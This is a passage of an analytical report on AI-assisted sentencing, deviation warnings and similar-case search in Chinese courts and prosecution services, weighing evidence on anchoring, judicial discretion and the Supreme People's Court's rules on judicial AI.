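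Timing could also explain the difference if many of the cases without AI were older. In 2018, China added a plea leniency system to its Criminal Procedure Law. Defendants who accept guilt and punishment receive lighter sentences, and the law generally requires courts to accept prosecutors' recommendations in these cases. *Conflict or cooperation* (2025) describes a significant shift in the balance of power between prosecutors and judges since 2018. Acceptance could therefore have risen in the same years that prosecutors started to use the software, even if the software had no effect.

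The time saving is the more believable of the two results, because searching for cases and drafting documents by hand is slow. It is still unclear how much of the 23 per cent saving comes from the sentencing and detention suggestions rather than from routine help such as sending files electronically. A court that wanted only the time saving might get most of it from the routine tools, which carry much less risk.

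Even if the AI did cause the higher acceptance rate, this would not show that sentences improved. Judges accept a recommendation when they agree with it or do not think it worth changing. Prosecutors may have proposed better sentences, or become better at predicting what judges would do. Prosecutors and judges also share the 206 System, so they may have looked at the same suggestion, which would make them agree more often whether or not it was right.

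Courts and prosecutors may become somewhat less dependent on one source. The Shanghai prosecutors have their own language-model system, and a tender for its 2026 upgrade, *检察法律监督通用认知基础语言模型子系统（2026年升级改造）建设项目采购需求*, bases the work on the national prosecution service's case data. But separate systems produce independent results only if they are trained on different material. A court's model trained on judgments that mostly follow prosecutors' recommendations will produce much the same numbers as a prosecutor's model.

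Wu and Lin also report that the system appears to reduce arbitrary detention and make sentences more consistent, but their summary gives no figures for either. The detention claim deserves the most attention, since telling a prosecutor that most similar suspects stayed free could spare someone months in custody. A convincing test would show the suggestion to a random selection of prosecutors, then compare them with the rest on how many suspects they detained and how many of those released failed to appear or committed new crimes. To test the claim about sentences, experienced judges could review a sample of files without knowing which ones had involved AI.

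The article is less favourable to the system than the two headline figures. It identifies problems with how much officials use the system, how accurate its output is, and how opaque its algorithms are. It also raises concerns that the system strengthens anchoring, reduces the defendant's part in the proceedings, and makes it easier for officials to avoid responsibility.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the influence of a first number on a later judgment. According to Wu and Lin's fieldwork, prosecutors who see the AI's recommended sentence first find it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts of the case might justify a different one. Prosecutors give the recommendation an authority it does not always deserve. Wu and Lin's summary does not measure how far the recommendation shifts a prosecutor's own estimate.

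There is good evidence that legal professionals are open to this kind of influence. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) cites experiments by Englich and colleagues (2006) in which experienced professionals shifted their sentences towards random, irrelevant numbers. In one experiment, the participants produced the number themselves by throwing two dice. A figure presented as a summary of thousands of judgments can presumably shift sentences further. But such a figure may also contain real information, so some movement towards it can be reasonable.

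Chinese judges were probably subject to anchoring before any AI was introduced. Lin and Ma (2018), in *Sentencing recommendations, anchoring effect and fairness in criminal justice*, studied 520 sentences in one city and concluded that prosecutors' recommendations anchored the prison terms, fines and probation periods that judges imposed. The effect may weaken when the court changes the charge, when the relevant facts change at trial, or when the defendant has a lawyer. Anchoring is harder to separate from ordinary agreement in real cases than in an experiment, because a judge and a prosecutor who read the same file should often reach similar numbers anyway. Still, if defence lawyers do weaken anchoring by giving judges reasons to reconsider, a tool that the defence cannot examine makes this harder.

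When suggested sentences influence first the prosecutor and then the judge, judges can accept more recommendations even as sentences get worse. Suppose the right sentence is 14 months. Without the system, the prosecutor would have proposed that, and the judge would have chosen something close to it. The prosecutor's system suggests 20 months, and she recommends 18. The judge sees the recommendation of 18 and a suggestion of 20 from her own system, so 18 seems moderate and she accepts it. The procuratorate counts the acceptance as a success, although the defendant serves four months too many.

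Experiments outside China also suggest that the order matters. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites two studies in which people followed an algorithm more closely when they saw its recommendation at the start than when they first gave their own provisional answer. It also cites Albright (2023), which isolated the effect of recommendations on judges' bail decisions and found that the recommendations changed how judges dealt with risk. Albright's evidence is closer to the Shanghai system than the dice experiments are, because the judges were deciding the cases of actual defendants.

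But judges do not always follow such tools. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports an experiment in which judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for defendants awaiting trial in the United States, 70 per cent of the time. Other studies in the review found frequent overrides. In sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the algorithm's recommendations. Some overrides are good decisions. In a study of 62 judges, a subset did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant facts that it had not used.

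A following rate of 70 per cent does not measure anchoring, because the judges would have reached some of those decisions anyway. The American results may also not apply well in Shanghai. A risk score predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime, which a court can later check. No later event shows whether a sentence for assault was correct, so a Shanghai prosecutor gets little feedback on when to distrust a recommended sentence. None of these experiments tested Chinese prosecutors or judges using the 206 System.

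Another explanation for what Wu and Lin saw is that a prosecutor may keep her own view of the case but follow the system's suggestion because it is safer. If she departs from it and the sentence turns out badly, she has to explain herself, whereas if she follows it she can point to the system. Wu and Lin describe this avoidance of responsibility, which looks the same as anchoring from the outside. Asking officials to form a view before they see the suggestion, as Wu and Lin propose for judges, should weaken anchoring, but it would have little effect on a prosecutor who is mainly worried about blame.

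### AI predictions in plea negotiations

The suggestion can also influence the defendant. Wu and Lin write that plea leniency cases make up 87 per cent of criminal cases in China, and that prosecutors may show defendants the AI's prediction during negotiations. In their hypothetical example, a prosecutor tells a defendant that the system predicts three to five years, and offers to recommend the lower end if he pleads guilty now. They do not say in their summary how common this practice is.

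A realistic prediction can help a defendant who has no idea what sentence to expect. But he hears it from the prosecutor, and his lawyer cannot use the system to check it. The prediction's accuracy also depends on the facts the prosecutor has entered. If the file leaves out that the victim has forgiven the defendant, the predicted range will probably be too high, and its lower end will look like a concession when it may be only the ordinary sentence.

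A predicted sentence can also mislead if it averages cases with and without guilty pleas. Suppose that defendants who plead guilty to a certain crime get 40 months on average, and those who do not get 50. If 87 per cent of the past cases involved guilty pleas, the overall average is 41.3 months. A defendant who takes that as his likely sentence after a contested trial will underestimate it by almost nine months. If a prosecutor then offers him 40 months for pleading guilty, the discount will look like 1.3 months instead of 10. The model could avoid this by predicting the two sentences separately, and a defendant needs both numbers to decide whether to plead guilty.

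Once the defendant has accepted the offer and the judge has accepted the recommendation, the sentence becomes another past case. If the system later learns from it, a number the software suggested will count as a judge's independent decision. Suppose the right sentence was 36 months and the first prediction was 40. Each defendant who then receives 40 makes the next prediction of 40 look more accurate. Wu and Lin warn that the algorithm reproduces and amplifies old patterns, and a high acceptance rate would speed this up.

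## How are the systems used to check judges?

Software that shows a judge how other courts decided similar cases can also show her superiors when her decision differs. Both uses need the same past cases and the same way of comparing them. For example, the software might advise a judge by showing her the sentences given in five similar cases before she decides, and it could check her work by comparing her draft with those sentences and sending the result to the head of her division.

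### Deviation warnings

When the SPC abolished the rule that superiors had to approve judgments in advance, it wanted another way to keep rulings consistent. Under the replacement, which Meng Yu and Guodong Du describe in The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*, the court president and the head of the judge's division should start a supervision procedure if a judgment conflicts with one from the same court or a higher court in a similar case.

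Some courts tried to detect such conflicts automatically with an "abnormal judgment warning", an early form of deviation warning that went to the judge's superiors. Courts used it mainly to check criminal sentences.

The Diplomat gives no threshold for how different a judgment had to be, and the choice of threshold matters a lot. One common method divides the gap between a sentence and the average by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the sentences spread around that average:

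gap = (sentence − average) / standard deviation

A simpler method uses the percentage difference from the average. Suppose a judge imposes 15 months, and the software compares this with one of two invented groups of eight similar cases:

| Similar sentences (months) | Average | Standard deviation | Gap | Warning above 2 standard deviations? | Warning above 20 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
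| 10, 11, 12, 12, 12, 12, 13, 14 | 12 | 1.1 | 2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 6, 8, 10, 12, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 12 | 3.7 | 0.8 | No | Yes |

In the second group, other judges had imposed sentences of 16 and 18 months, so 15 months is hardly unusual, but the percentage rule still produces a warning.

If judges respond to warnings by staying close to the average, the spread of sentences shrinks, and under the standard-deviation rule smaller departures then trigger a warning. With the second group, a judge could choose anything from about 4.5 to 19.5 months without a warning. If sentences converged until they looked like the first group, she could choose only from about 9.8 to 14.2 months, although the law had not changed.

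Any such rule also depends on the system finding similar cases. Judges who used these systems told Yu and Du that the recommended cases were not similar enough to be of much use. A poor match wastes a few minutes when a judge only wants advice, but if it triggers a warning to her superiors, she may have to explain a difference in outcome that merely reflects different facts.

Nor do deviation warnings catch a mistake that matches the usual outcome, such as 12 months for a defendant who deserves six.

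Some systems now run this check before the judgment is final. The University of Cologne's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (2026), which draws on fieldwork and documents, describes alerts on draft judgments that diverge from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some platforms also propose a correction. The paper also reports that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what counts as a similar case. A judge might therefore receive an alert for departing from her court's policy even though her draft is legally sound.

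### How a rule becomes a warning model

Most of Shanghai's warning models check narrow points rather than whether a whole judgment looks unusual. The lists in the supervision tender total 244 models that check how courts handle cases, 49 of which concern the wording of documents.

Jia explains that a judge who proposes a model has to express the problem as a short, specific rule that a computer can test. The judge and her colleagues then build the model on a visual platform that requires little programming. They run it on their own court's past cases and check every flagged case by hand. If there are too many false alarms, they change the rule and try again. Once the model is precise enough, it screens past cases from the whole city, and each court checks its own flagged cases. Only after that, the model enters the live case-handling system for a test.

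This procedure should remove many bad models, but it mainly tests whether the flagged cases contain real problems. If a model flags 100 cases and 95 contain a mistake, its precision is 95 per cent, even if it missed 500 others. Jia says the project team must also re-examine any model that has not produced an alert for a long time, but he doesn't describe a search for mistakes that active models have missed.

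The finished model runs when a case reaches certain points. In the supervision tender, the common points are filing, allocation to a judge, scheduling of the hearing, the final draft of the judgment, and closure. Enforcement cases have additional points, such as when new money arrives in the court's account.

One model, for example, checks whether a judge who moves a small claim to the ordinary procedure has issued a ruling on the change. It runs on the eighth day after she clicks to change the procedure, and again at the final draft. If the ruling is missing, it alerts the judge, her assistant and the clerk.

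Checking the final draft is especially useful because the parties have not yet received the judgment. Once they have, according to Jia, the court must issue a correction even for a small mistake, and an error in the order itself can require a retrial.

The court specified in more detail who receives alerts from a group of models that deal with related cases. At filing, the alert goes to the person who registers the case and the person who approves the registration. Later it goes to the judge in charge and her assistant. The person chiefly responsible sees a pop-up, while the presiding judge, the other judges on the panel and the clerk see a static notice. The judge's colleagues may therefore know about an alert even if she closes it at once.

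Court presidents and division heads can also receive alerts, according to Jia, who says the system automatically sends them reminders about slow cases. An alert in Shanghai can therefore be a private reminder, a notice to colleagues or a report to a superior, depending on the model's settings.

### Plain errors and discretion

The least controversial models catch plain errors, such as a missing compulsory fine, which the judge can check against the statute and add. Other models in the supervision tender look for a criminal judgment that leaves out the defence lawyer's opinion, a missing notice of the right to appeal, or a hearing held less than three days after a criminal case resumed. These checks protect the parties and cover only matters on which the law gives judges no choice.

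Other models cover decisions where the law gives the judge discretion. The case-assistance tender includes models for suspended sentences in official misconduct cases, fines for fraud, damages for patent infringement, and damages for trademark infringement on e-commerce platforms. For example, one judge could reasonably award 200,000 yuan and another 300,000 yuan for the same infringement.

Some models concern questions of law. One applies when an insurer tries to recover money from a driver after an accident, and it treats a driver whose licence the authorities had taken away as having no valid qualification. Another covers whether someone who sells goods by livestream is an employee of the platform. Normally both sides would argue such a point, and an appeal court could settle it. A warning model shows every judge in the city the high court's preferred answer, possibly before anyone has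 argued the point in the case at hand. A consistent answer is useful to drivers and insurers, but it matters a lot who chose it and whether a judge can safely disagree.

The high court lists error models and discretion models separately for criminal cases but mixes them for intellectual property cases. The intellectual property list puts a model that catches notary costs claimed twice beside the one for patent damages. If judges receive both kinds of alert in the same form, they may treat an unusual award as a mistake to fix.

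The case-assistance tender also includes a direct comparison between judges. When different judges hear a series of cases with the same parties and type of dispute, the software compares their results and warns of possible inconsistency. This is probably the fairest kind of deviation check, because the cases are much more alike than those a general search would find. The court also wants to use the analysis to improve how it allocates cases. If two judges disagree about the same set of contracts, assigning all the cases to one of them may be a better remedy than questioning either judge's work.

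### Silent and forced alerts

The supervision tender divides alerts into silent and forced ones according to the risk of error. It doesn't define them further, but a silent alert presumably stays on the case page until the judge looks at it, while a forced one interrupts her. If a judge doesn't respond to a low-risk alert for a long time, the system can make it forced for a while. Court staff set when this starts and how long it lasts.

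When she responds, she first marks the alert as helpful or unhelpful. She can then choose a more specific answer, for example that it served as a reminder, that the matter needs discussion, or that she checked the point and made a change. These examples fit a forgotten fine better than a suspended sentence, because none of them means "I considered this and have good reason to decide differently". She could give that reason in the written remarks the system also collects, but the court asked for this feedback in order to evaluate the models. The tender does not require the system to accept her reason as a complete answer.

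The software also measures how promptly each court responds, and it lists models whose alerts have had no feedback in the past week, month or three months. Court leaders who want good figures therefore have a reason to press judges to answer. The tender does not describe forced alerts as blocking a judgment. Jia does describe a block, but on the court's replies to petitioners. If the software classifies a reply as empty, it stops the reply and shows a warning. Blocking a suspended sentence in this way would be much more serious.

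### The court leadership's case

Jia argues that warning models can prevent the mistakes that appeals and file reviews catch late, because the models run continuously on every case and combine information that no single judge has.

One model finds all the debtors who have paid but are still under a court's ban on luxury spending because nobody lifted it. It does this by comparing the list of restricted people with the list of completed cases. Once the model is in the case system, it prompts the judge to lift the restriction as soon as a debtor has paid. Another model looks for judgments about the same road accident that together exceed the compulsory insurance limit, which can happen even if each judge decided her own case correctly on the information she had.

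His figures show that the courts have been very active. By June 2024 they had put more than 590 models into wider use, including dozens that promote consistency in areas such as the sale of counterfeit goods and rewards for employees' inventions. The 923 suspected sham lawsuits are a more concrete result. But he doesn't report whether mistakes, successful appeals or retrials became less common, which is the evidence needed to support a claim about prevention. The high court could publish the number of correction rulings per thousand judgments before and after a model went live, and compare it with the rate for errors that no model covered.

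Jia also wants court leaders to supervise more precisely, through what he calls "smart review". The legal representatives whose clients received suspended sentences unusually often are now on a monitoring list. When one of them appears in a case, the system alerts court leaders, who must review the case within a set time. This is a reasonable response to a corruption risk, but it means a defendant's sentence gets extra scrutiny because of the results his representative got for other clients. He may have chosen her because she is good at her job.

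It also brings back part of the old approval system, since a leader who didn't hear the case examines the judge's work. Unlike in the old system, leaders look at selected cases for a stated reason. Jia doesn't explain what happens if the leader and the judge disagree about the sentence.

After an alert, the court sends a reminder if it finds a minor flaw, requires a correction if it finds a procedural fault, and uses the legal procedure for reopening cases if it finds a serious mistake. A judge who disregards alerts, seriously breaks the law or procedure, and causes a major error may also face a disciplinary inquiry. On this account, a judge who disagrees with an alert but follows the law should not face one.

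Jia sets three principles for the whole programme. Judges must remain the decision-makers, so an algorithm only supplies a reference answer. Courts must keep their data secure. The models must be reliable, meaning that people can explain, test and verify every part of them.

The first principle doesn't fit easily with his hopes for the future. He writes that computers that turn law into code and produce standardised, automated results would greatly improve the quality of law and public trust in the courts. He also accepts that judges already work under the platform's "gaze" and that answering alerts has become part of their daily work. If a judge received a complete result from the computer and her superiors could see any change she made, she would still formally decide the case, but she would probably change the result less often than she should.

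The SPC's president, Zhang Jun, warned in his March 2026 report to the national legislature that reliance on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

### Automation as control

*Smart Courts, Smart Justice?*, Straton Papagianneas's 2024 dissertation at Leiden University, gives a less favourable account of this kind of supervision. It examines platforms in Jiangxi Province and the city of Yibin that the judiciary had presented as models for other courts. Papagianneas argues that Chinese courts want judges to decide ordinary cases by law and without improper interference, but also want to preserve a controlled way for leaders to intervene in sensitive cases on behalf of the party-state. In his view, these aims are hard to combine, but automation helps with both because it makes sensitive cases easier to find.

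In Jiangxi, staff used to report sensitive cases largely at their own discretion, and leaders learned of some of them too late. The new platform screens every case at filing and sends the sensitive ones to a court leader, who has to choose a supervisory measure on the platform. The leader can probably review the file, ask the judge to reconsider or refer the case to a committee. The platform also checks for procedural errors at 41 points.

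Because judges can work only through the platform, it records what they do, and superiors can easily compare them with their colleagues. Higher courts may use the data to evaluate judges' performance. Papagianneas calls the result a "digital iron cage".

The platform also constrains leaders by recording each measure they take, a record they had often avoided leaving. This should make it harder for a court president to influence a case with a private phone call. Judges may therefore gain some protection against improper pressure even as official supervision becomes more frequent, so describing the technology only as a loss of judicial independence is too simple.

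*Smart courts, smart justice?* also explains that the people who build such systems may not see these aims as contradictory, because China's political and intellectual elite believe justice must be scientific to be fair and legitimate. Jia's article fits this description well, since he thinks a machine's lack of passion brings it closer to an ideal of law.

Papagianneas relied on official reports and did not study how judges use the platforms. His work is therefore good evidence of what courts want from automation, but it cannot show how much pressure a judge in Shanghai feels. But Shanghai's programme shares some important features with Jiangxi's platform, including automatic screening, alerts to leaders and records of how people respond.

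*Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) traces how Chinese courts came to use automated analysis to monitor judges and standardise their decisions. Stern and her colleagues accept that the technology strengthens social control, but they question the common view of China as a model of digital authoritarianism, because the data are incomplete and courts often haven't tested the algorithms. They warn that the technology could weaken judicial authority, increase inequality among people who use the courts, and create new gaps in what the state knows about its own officials.

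If leaders rely on models that flag unusual suspended sentences, they could miss a corrupt judge who does favours in ways that no model measures, such as delaying a case or excluding a document. They might trust her because her record shows no alerts.

Their article appeared two years before Shanghai's digital court programme began. The repeated checks that Jia describes partly address their criticism of untested algorithms, at least for simple rules. The checks address it less well for models of judges' discretion, because a court cannot establish the correct damages in a patent case by checking the file again.

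A provincial high court told the Cologne researcher that the change was a move from "person-watching-person" to "algorithm-watching-person". The phrase leaves out the people who write the rules, choose who receives each alert and decide what to do with it, and in Shanghai many of those people are judges.

### Is a judge still free to depart from the usual outcome?

Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argues that automating Chinese courts limits judges' discretion. According to The Decoder, she thinks automation might make courts somewhat fairer and more efficient, but would give judges' own judgment, training and experience a smaller role and make people dependent on technology.

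A deviation warning can push a judge toward the usual outcome without forbidding any other, because departing from it takes more work. Suppose a judge closes 274 cases a year, the national average for a basic court in 2022. If one decision in five would trigger a warning, and each warning takes 20 minutes to answer, she would spend about 18 hours a year answering them. She could avoid that work by always choosing the usual outcome. The figures for the warnings are invented, but the incentive exists whenever only departures require an explanation. It is stronger if her superiors see the warnings and also influence her career.

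The best reply is that unchecked discretion harms people too. If two defendants injure someone in much the same way, and one goes to prison while the other gets a suspended sentence because a different judge heard his case, the first has a serious complaint. He will probably never learn of the difference, because he sees only his own judgment. Judges have discretion so that they can respond to the facts of a case, and a judge who has done so should be able to give a reason, as appeal courts already expect.

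This reply justifies asking for reasons, but it does not fully justify sending alerts to superiors. Unlike an appeal court, a division head who receives an alert need not consider both parties' arguments or explain a decision to them. Some disagreement will remain because people mean different things by fairness. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compare Chinese courts with courts in the United States, Britain and Australia, and argue that shared terms such as "fairness" and "bias" hide fundamentally different interpretations. Jia gives great weight to different judges reaching equal results, while Zhang worries more about losing the individual judge's assessment.

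A judge remains free in practice if she can settle a discretion alert with a short reason, but much less so if the alert goes to her division head or keeps coming back until she changes her draft. Shanghai's design allows both alerts to superiors and repeated prompts. However, its escalation rule applies to low-risk alerts that get no response, and explaining a decision counts as a response.

Neither Jia nor Papagianneas reports how often judges keep a decision after an alert. The high court could count these decisions for each discretion model and follow them through appeal. If judges almost always changed their decisions after an alert, and the few they kept were usually upheld on appeal, the alerts would probably be pushing judges away from sound decisions.

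## What rules govern the use of AI by Chinese courts?

Three national documents apply when software recommends past cases to a judge in Shanghai. The SPC's 2020 opinions and 2024 rules set out when judges must look for past cases and how much weight to give them. Its December 2022 opinions set out what AI may do in a court. A further document, on AI-assisted adjudication, was still a draft in November 2026.

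The first three are policy documents, not statutes or judicial interpretations. The law firm CMS's *PRC Supreme Court issues Guiding Opinion on using 'Precedents'* describes the 2020 opinions as a type of document that normally binds courts in practice, although it is not technically law.

A losing party can appeal on the ground that the judge misapplied a statute. If the judge instead departed from a policy document, by skipping a search or relying too heavily on software, the party would probably still have to show that the judgment was wrong in fact or law, or that the court broke a statutory rule of procedure. Court presidents, division heads and higher courts are therefore mainly responsible for enforcing the policy documents.

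### When must a judge search for similar cases?

The SPC's trial opinions on similar-case search took effect on 31 July 2020. They require judges to search in four situations, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2020). A judge must search if someone proposes sending the case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the adjudication committee, a group of senior judges who discuss difficult cases. The judge must also search if the legal rule is unclear or courts have not agreed on one, or if the court president or division head says to. The fourth situation is an open-ended category, "other relevant circumstances".

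The national rules therefore did not require a search in a routine loan dispute. Some courts required searches in more cases. The Chinese law firm Han Kun Law Offices (2020) notes in *对最高人民法院《关于统一法律适用加强类案检索的指导意见（试行）》的解读* that Beijing's high court had already issued an order in December 2019 requiring searches in all ordinary civil cases.

Court leaders' power to demand a search can turn an alert from Shanghai's warning models into a formal task. A division head who receives an alert about a draft judgment can order the judge to search, and the judge must then report the results in writing. Without such an order, the judge could answer the alert with a click.

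The SPC defines a similar case as one that a court has finally decided and that resembles the present case in its basic facts, disputed points, legal issues, "etc." The Chinese wording leaves it unclear whether a case must match on all three aspects. The Library of Congress translates the list with "or". On that reading, a case that shares only a legal issue counts as similar, but Shanghai's push function has no list for such cases. The function also compares the parties' claims, which the SPC's definition does not mention. A judge who relies only on the pushed list could therefore miss cases that the SPC would treat as similar.

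The opinions rank the sources a judge has to search. These sources include typical cases, which the Supreme People's Court publishes as models but which have less authority than guiding cases.

| Order | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SPC guiding cases | The court should refer to them |
| 2 | SPC typical cases and the SPC's own judgments | The court may consider them |
| 3 | Reference cases and judgments from the province's high court | The court may consider them |
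| 4 | Judgments of the next higher court and of the judge's own court | The court may consider them |

Except for guiding cases, judges should give priority to cases from the past three years. Once a judge has found a similar case in one category, she does not have to search the categories below it. This saves time, but it can hide disagreement between courts. For example, a judge who stops after finding one SPC typical case in favour of a tenant would not see five recent Shanghai judgments in favour of the landlord. Under the opinions, conflicts between past cases go to a procedure that the SPC created in 2019, but a judge who stops searching early may not find the conflict and so cannot refer it.

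Courts should *canzhao* (参照) guiding cases and may *cankao* (参考), or consult, other cases. China Daily's *SPC issues guidance on case retrieval for consistency in legal decisions* (2020), which reprints a notice from the SPC's English website, translates *canzhao* as "comply". "Comply" is too strong, because a guiding case gives way to a later statute, judicial interpretation or guiding case, and a judge can find that her case is different. Courts also cite guiding cases in their reasoning, not as the legal basis for their decisions.

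Guo Feng, a former SPC judge, nevertheless calls guiding cases "de facto binding", according to *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, a post on the specialist blog Supreme People's Court Monitor. This may be what the SPC expects, but China's procedural laws do not make failure to follow a guiding case a separate ground of appeal, so the losing party would have to argue that the judge misapplied the law.

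The judge in charge of the case is responsible for the accuracy of the search. She can search by keyword, by statute or through linked cases, and software can do much of this work. She must then compare each result with her own case and decide whether the two are similar, so a match score of 82 does not determine whether a case is similar under the rules.

When a judge is required to search for similar cases, she must record the search in the internal report on the case or in a separate search report. The report must cover the platform, the search method and how she used the results, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020). A judge who searched by keyword can easily describe her method. If the software recommended the cases automatically, she could name the software but could not explain why it chose them.

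The search report goes into the case file, where a superior can check it. Courts must also compile their search results regularly, circulate them within the court system and file them with the court above. But the opinions set no penalty for a judge who fails to search. If her judgment is wrong, separate rules on judicial responsibility determine whether she is held responsible.

The SPC later wrote more detailed rules for its own judges. Its December 2021 measures have 20 articles and clarify when and where those judges must search for similar cases, according to CMS's *PRC Supreme People's Court Enacts New Document to Unify Standards* (2021).

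### The case database and the wider duty to search

The SPC's rules on the People's Court Case Database took effect on 8 May 2024. Most of their 30 articles cover how cases enter the database, how courts use them and how the SPC removes outdated ones. China Justice Observer's *SPC Issues Guidelines for Chinese Court Case Database* (2024) classes the rules as a judicial policy document, like the 2020 opinions.

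Article 19 appears to extend the duty to search to every case. In the American patent firm SLW's translation, courts at all levels "shall search the case database" when hearing a case and decide with reference to similar cases in it, with no exception for simple disputes (*China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation*). 周 and colleagues, who belong to the SPC research group that works on cases, describe the duty in equally general terms in *人民法院案例库若干重要问题解读* (2024).

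Susan Finder, who runs the Supreme People's Court Monitor, reads the rule more narrowly in *Update on the People's Court Case Database*. She writes that judges must check the database when they carry out a similar-case search, which would leave the four situations of 2020 in place. The wording favours the broader reading, but the narrower one is easier to comply with in a busy court. A judge with 274 cases a year who spent ten minutes searching in each would need about 46 hours a year.

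This is a good practical argument for similar-case push, which searches the same database without taking her time. It is less clear whether an automatic list fulfils her duty, because Article 19 puts the duty on the court and does not mention software. A cautious judge would at least open the list and compare the cases with her own. If the software found nothing above its cut-off of 70, she would have to run a search herself to be sure.

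Judges may draw on the reasoning of a case in the database but may not use the case as the basis for a judgment. For example, if a reference case holds that a dealer must tell buyers about earlier crashes, a judge can adopt the argument but must still base the decision on a statute or judicial interpretation. When prosecutors or parties cite a case from the database, the court must respond to the citation in its judgment.

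The rules do not clearly fix the rank of reference cases. According to Finder, their main drafters wrote in an article that these cases have more force than any others except guiding cases. The ranking in the 2020 opinions omits them because the SPC created the category later. If a Shanghai judge finds a reference case from another province that conflicts with a judgment of the Shanghai High People's Court, she should give the reference case more weight according to the drafters' article, but the 2020 opinions do not settle the question.

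An update to the 2020 opinions could fix this. Finder expected any new version to include the database and the Fadawang answers. At the end of 2025, the Supreme People's Court Monitor's overview of the case system still referred readers to the 2020 opinions.

The database is also small for such a broad duty, even though most cases in the country's courts raise familiar questions. It held 5,216 reference cases on 23 December 2025, and the rules generally allow no more than two on the same legal question. If the courts keep to this limit, the reference cases cover about 2,600 to 5,200 questions, or more if some cases settle several.

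Finder asked several experienced judges in major cities what they thought of the database. They found it helpful when it contained a similar case, but several said it held too few cases in any one area to allow comparison. One complained that the editors had removed too many facts. Her sample was small and informal, but the last complaint is important for similar-case push because even good software cannot match cases on facts that editors have left out.

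The database rules have a clearer means of enforcement than the 2020 opinions. Under Article 22, courts consider a judge's use of database cases when evaluating the quality of the judge's work. A judge who ignores the database may therefore get a worse evaluation even if nobody appeals. This could also encourage judges to cite cases that barely fit. To avoid that, evaluators would have to read how the judge compared the cited case with the one being decided, instead of counting citations.

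The Fadawang answers have a weaker status. The SPC says they are not binding and are for reference only, but they can carry more weight in practice. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, judges at an SPC forum in August 2024 said that cases going to senior leaders or a specialised meeting must include a report on a search of both collections. In those cases, the judge's superiors will see any answer she departs from.

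### The five principles for AI

The main rules on AI itself are in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which the Supreme People's Court issued on 8 December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's public release. Their 20 articles mention language models only as a subject for research.

The opinions promote AI as well as limit it. The SPC wanted courts to have a fuller system of AI support by 2025 and "whole-process high-level intelligent support" by 2030. It told them to support the development of similar-case push, evidence review and document drafting, and also of warnings about judgments that deviate from the usual standard. Shanghai's courts are therefore following national policy when they build such tools. The limits come from five principles:

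| Principle | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Security and legality | Courts must not use illegal AI products, and must protect state secrets, data and personal information |
| Fairness and justice | Products must be free from discrimination, and faults in models or data must not make trials less fair |
| Supporting adjudication | AI may assist, but judges decide and bear responsibility |
| Transparency and credibility | Every part of a system must be open to examination, evaluation and registration, and its abilities and limits must be clear |
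| Public order and good customs | AI must respect public morals and the "Core Socialist Values", and courts must manage ethical risks |

The third principle is the auxiliary principle. In the SPC's English translation, "AI shall not make judicial decision substituting for the judge in any case", however far the technology advances. The results AI produces are "for supplemental references only". Court personnel must make every decision, and "all judicial accountability ultimately falls on the decision-maker".

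Under this rule, a court could not let software decide small claims and issue the judgments, even if tests showed that it made fewer mistakes than judges, because the SPC did not make the rule depend on accuracy. A judge also could not defend a sentence by saying that the system had calculated it.

But the principle is much less clear about how far the software may influence a judge. Suppose a judge accepts the software's suggested sentence in all 50 of her dangerous-driving cases after a quick look at each file. Formally, she made every decision and the suggestions were only references. The opinions do not specify how much of the file she has to read, or whether she should form her own view before she sees the suggested sentence. A court could comply with the principle's wording while its judges did little more than approve the software's output.

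Under this principle, AI results are also only a reference for "judicial supervision and management." A division head who receives a deviation warning may use it as a reason to read the file, but should not treat it as proof that the judge made a mistake. A judge can cite the principle in response to a superior who relies on the warning alone.

### The right to decline AI

The same article gives all users "the rights to decide whether or not to use judicial AI assistance". They can also stop using an AI product or service.

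A judge who doesn't want a suggested sentence can use this right simply by closing the panel and working from the file. She can also close similar-case push, but the SPC's rules on searching for similar cases still apply, so she may have to find the cases herself.

The right to refuse works less well for warnings. If an alert goes to both the judge and the division head, both are users, and the judge's refusal does not stop the division head from reading it. Shanghai's forced alerts are also hard to reconcile with a right to stop using the service. The high court could reply that a simple program that checks whether a ruling is missing isn't AI. The opinions do not define AI in a way that would settle this.

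A defendant has no obvious right to stop the judge from using AI in his case. He can decline a service he uses himself, such as a court's legal advice program, but the user of a sentencing tool is the judge.

The right to refuse also depends on the consequences of refusing. If a court scored judges on how often they used the new tools, a judge could still decline but would get a lower score. The opinions do not forbid such scoring, and they urge courts to get more staff to take part, which gives court leaders a reason to count users.

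### Transparency, evaluation and ethics

Under the transparency principle, the relevant authorities must be able to examine how a system collects data, processes legal language and reaches its results. The SPC wants systems that people can interpret, test and verify. When a court uses a product, an easily understood notice must describe the product's capabilities and limits.

A court can test a language model by giving it cases with known answers, even if nobody can fully explain how the model reaches its answers. Interpreting the model is much harder because the reasons it displays may not match its actual calculation. If the SPC applied the standard strictly, it would probably exclude many models that courts now want to buy. Courts could realistically meet the standard if testing alone were enough, but they would have to carry out and record the tests.

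The SPC wants courts to carry out ethical reviews, compliance reviews and security assessments through bodies such as a judicial AI ethics council. It did not specify which bodies should examine the systems, set a minimum accuracy or require courts to wait for approval before using a product. In the English version, the stated purpose of the reviews is to reduce cybersecurity risks. A secure sentencing model that treats unemployed defendants too harshly would clearly violate the fairness principle, but it falls outside that purpose.

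The opinions make the SPC responsible for guiding and regulating how lower courts build their systems. They also require a way to investigate who is responsible when AI creates moral or ethical risks. But they set no penalty for courts that break the principles and no procedure for complaining about a system. Some local courts, including Shenzhen's, have written more detailed guidelines.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026?

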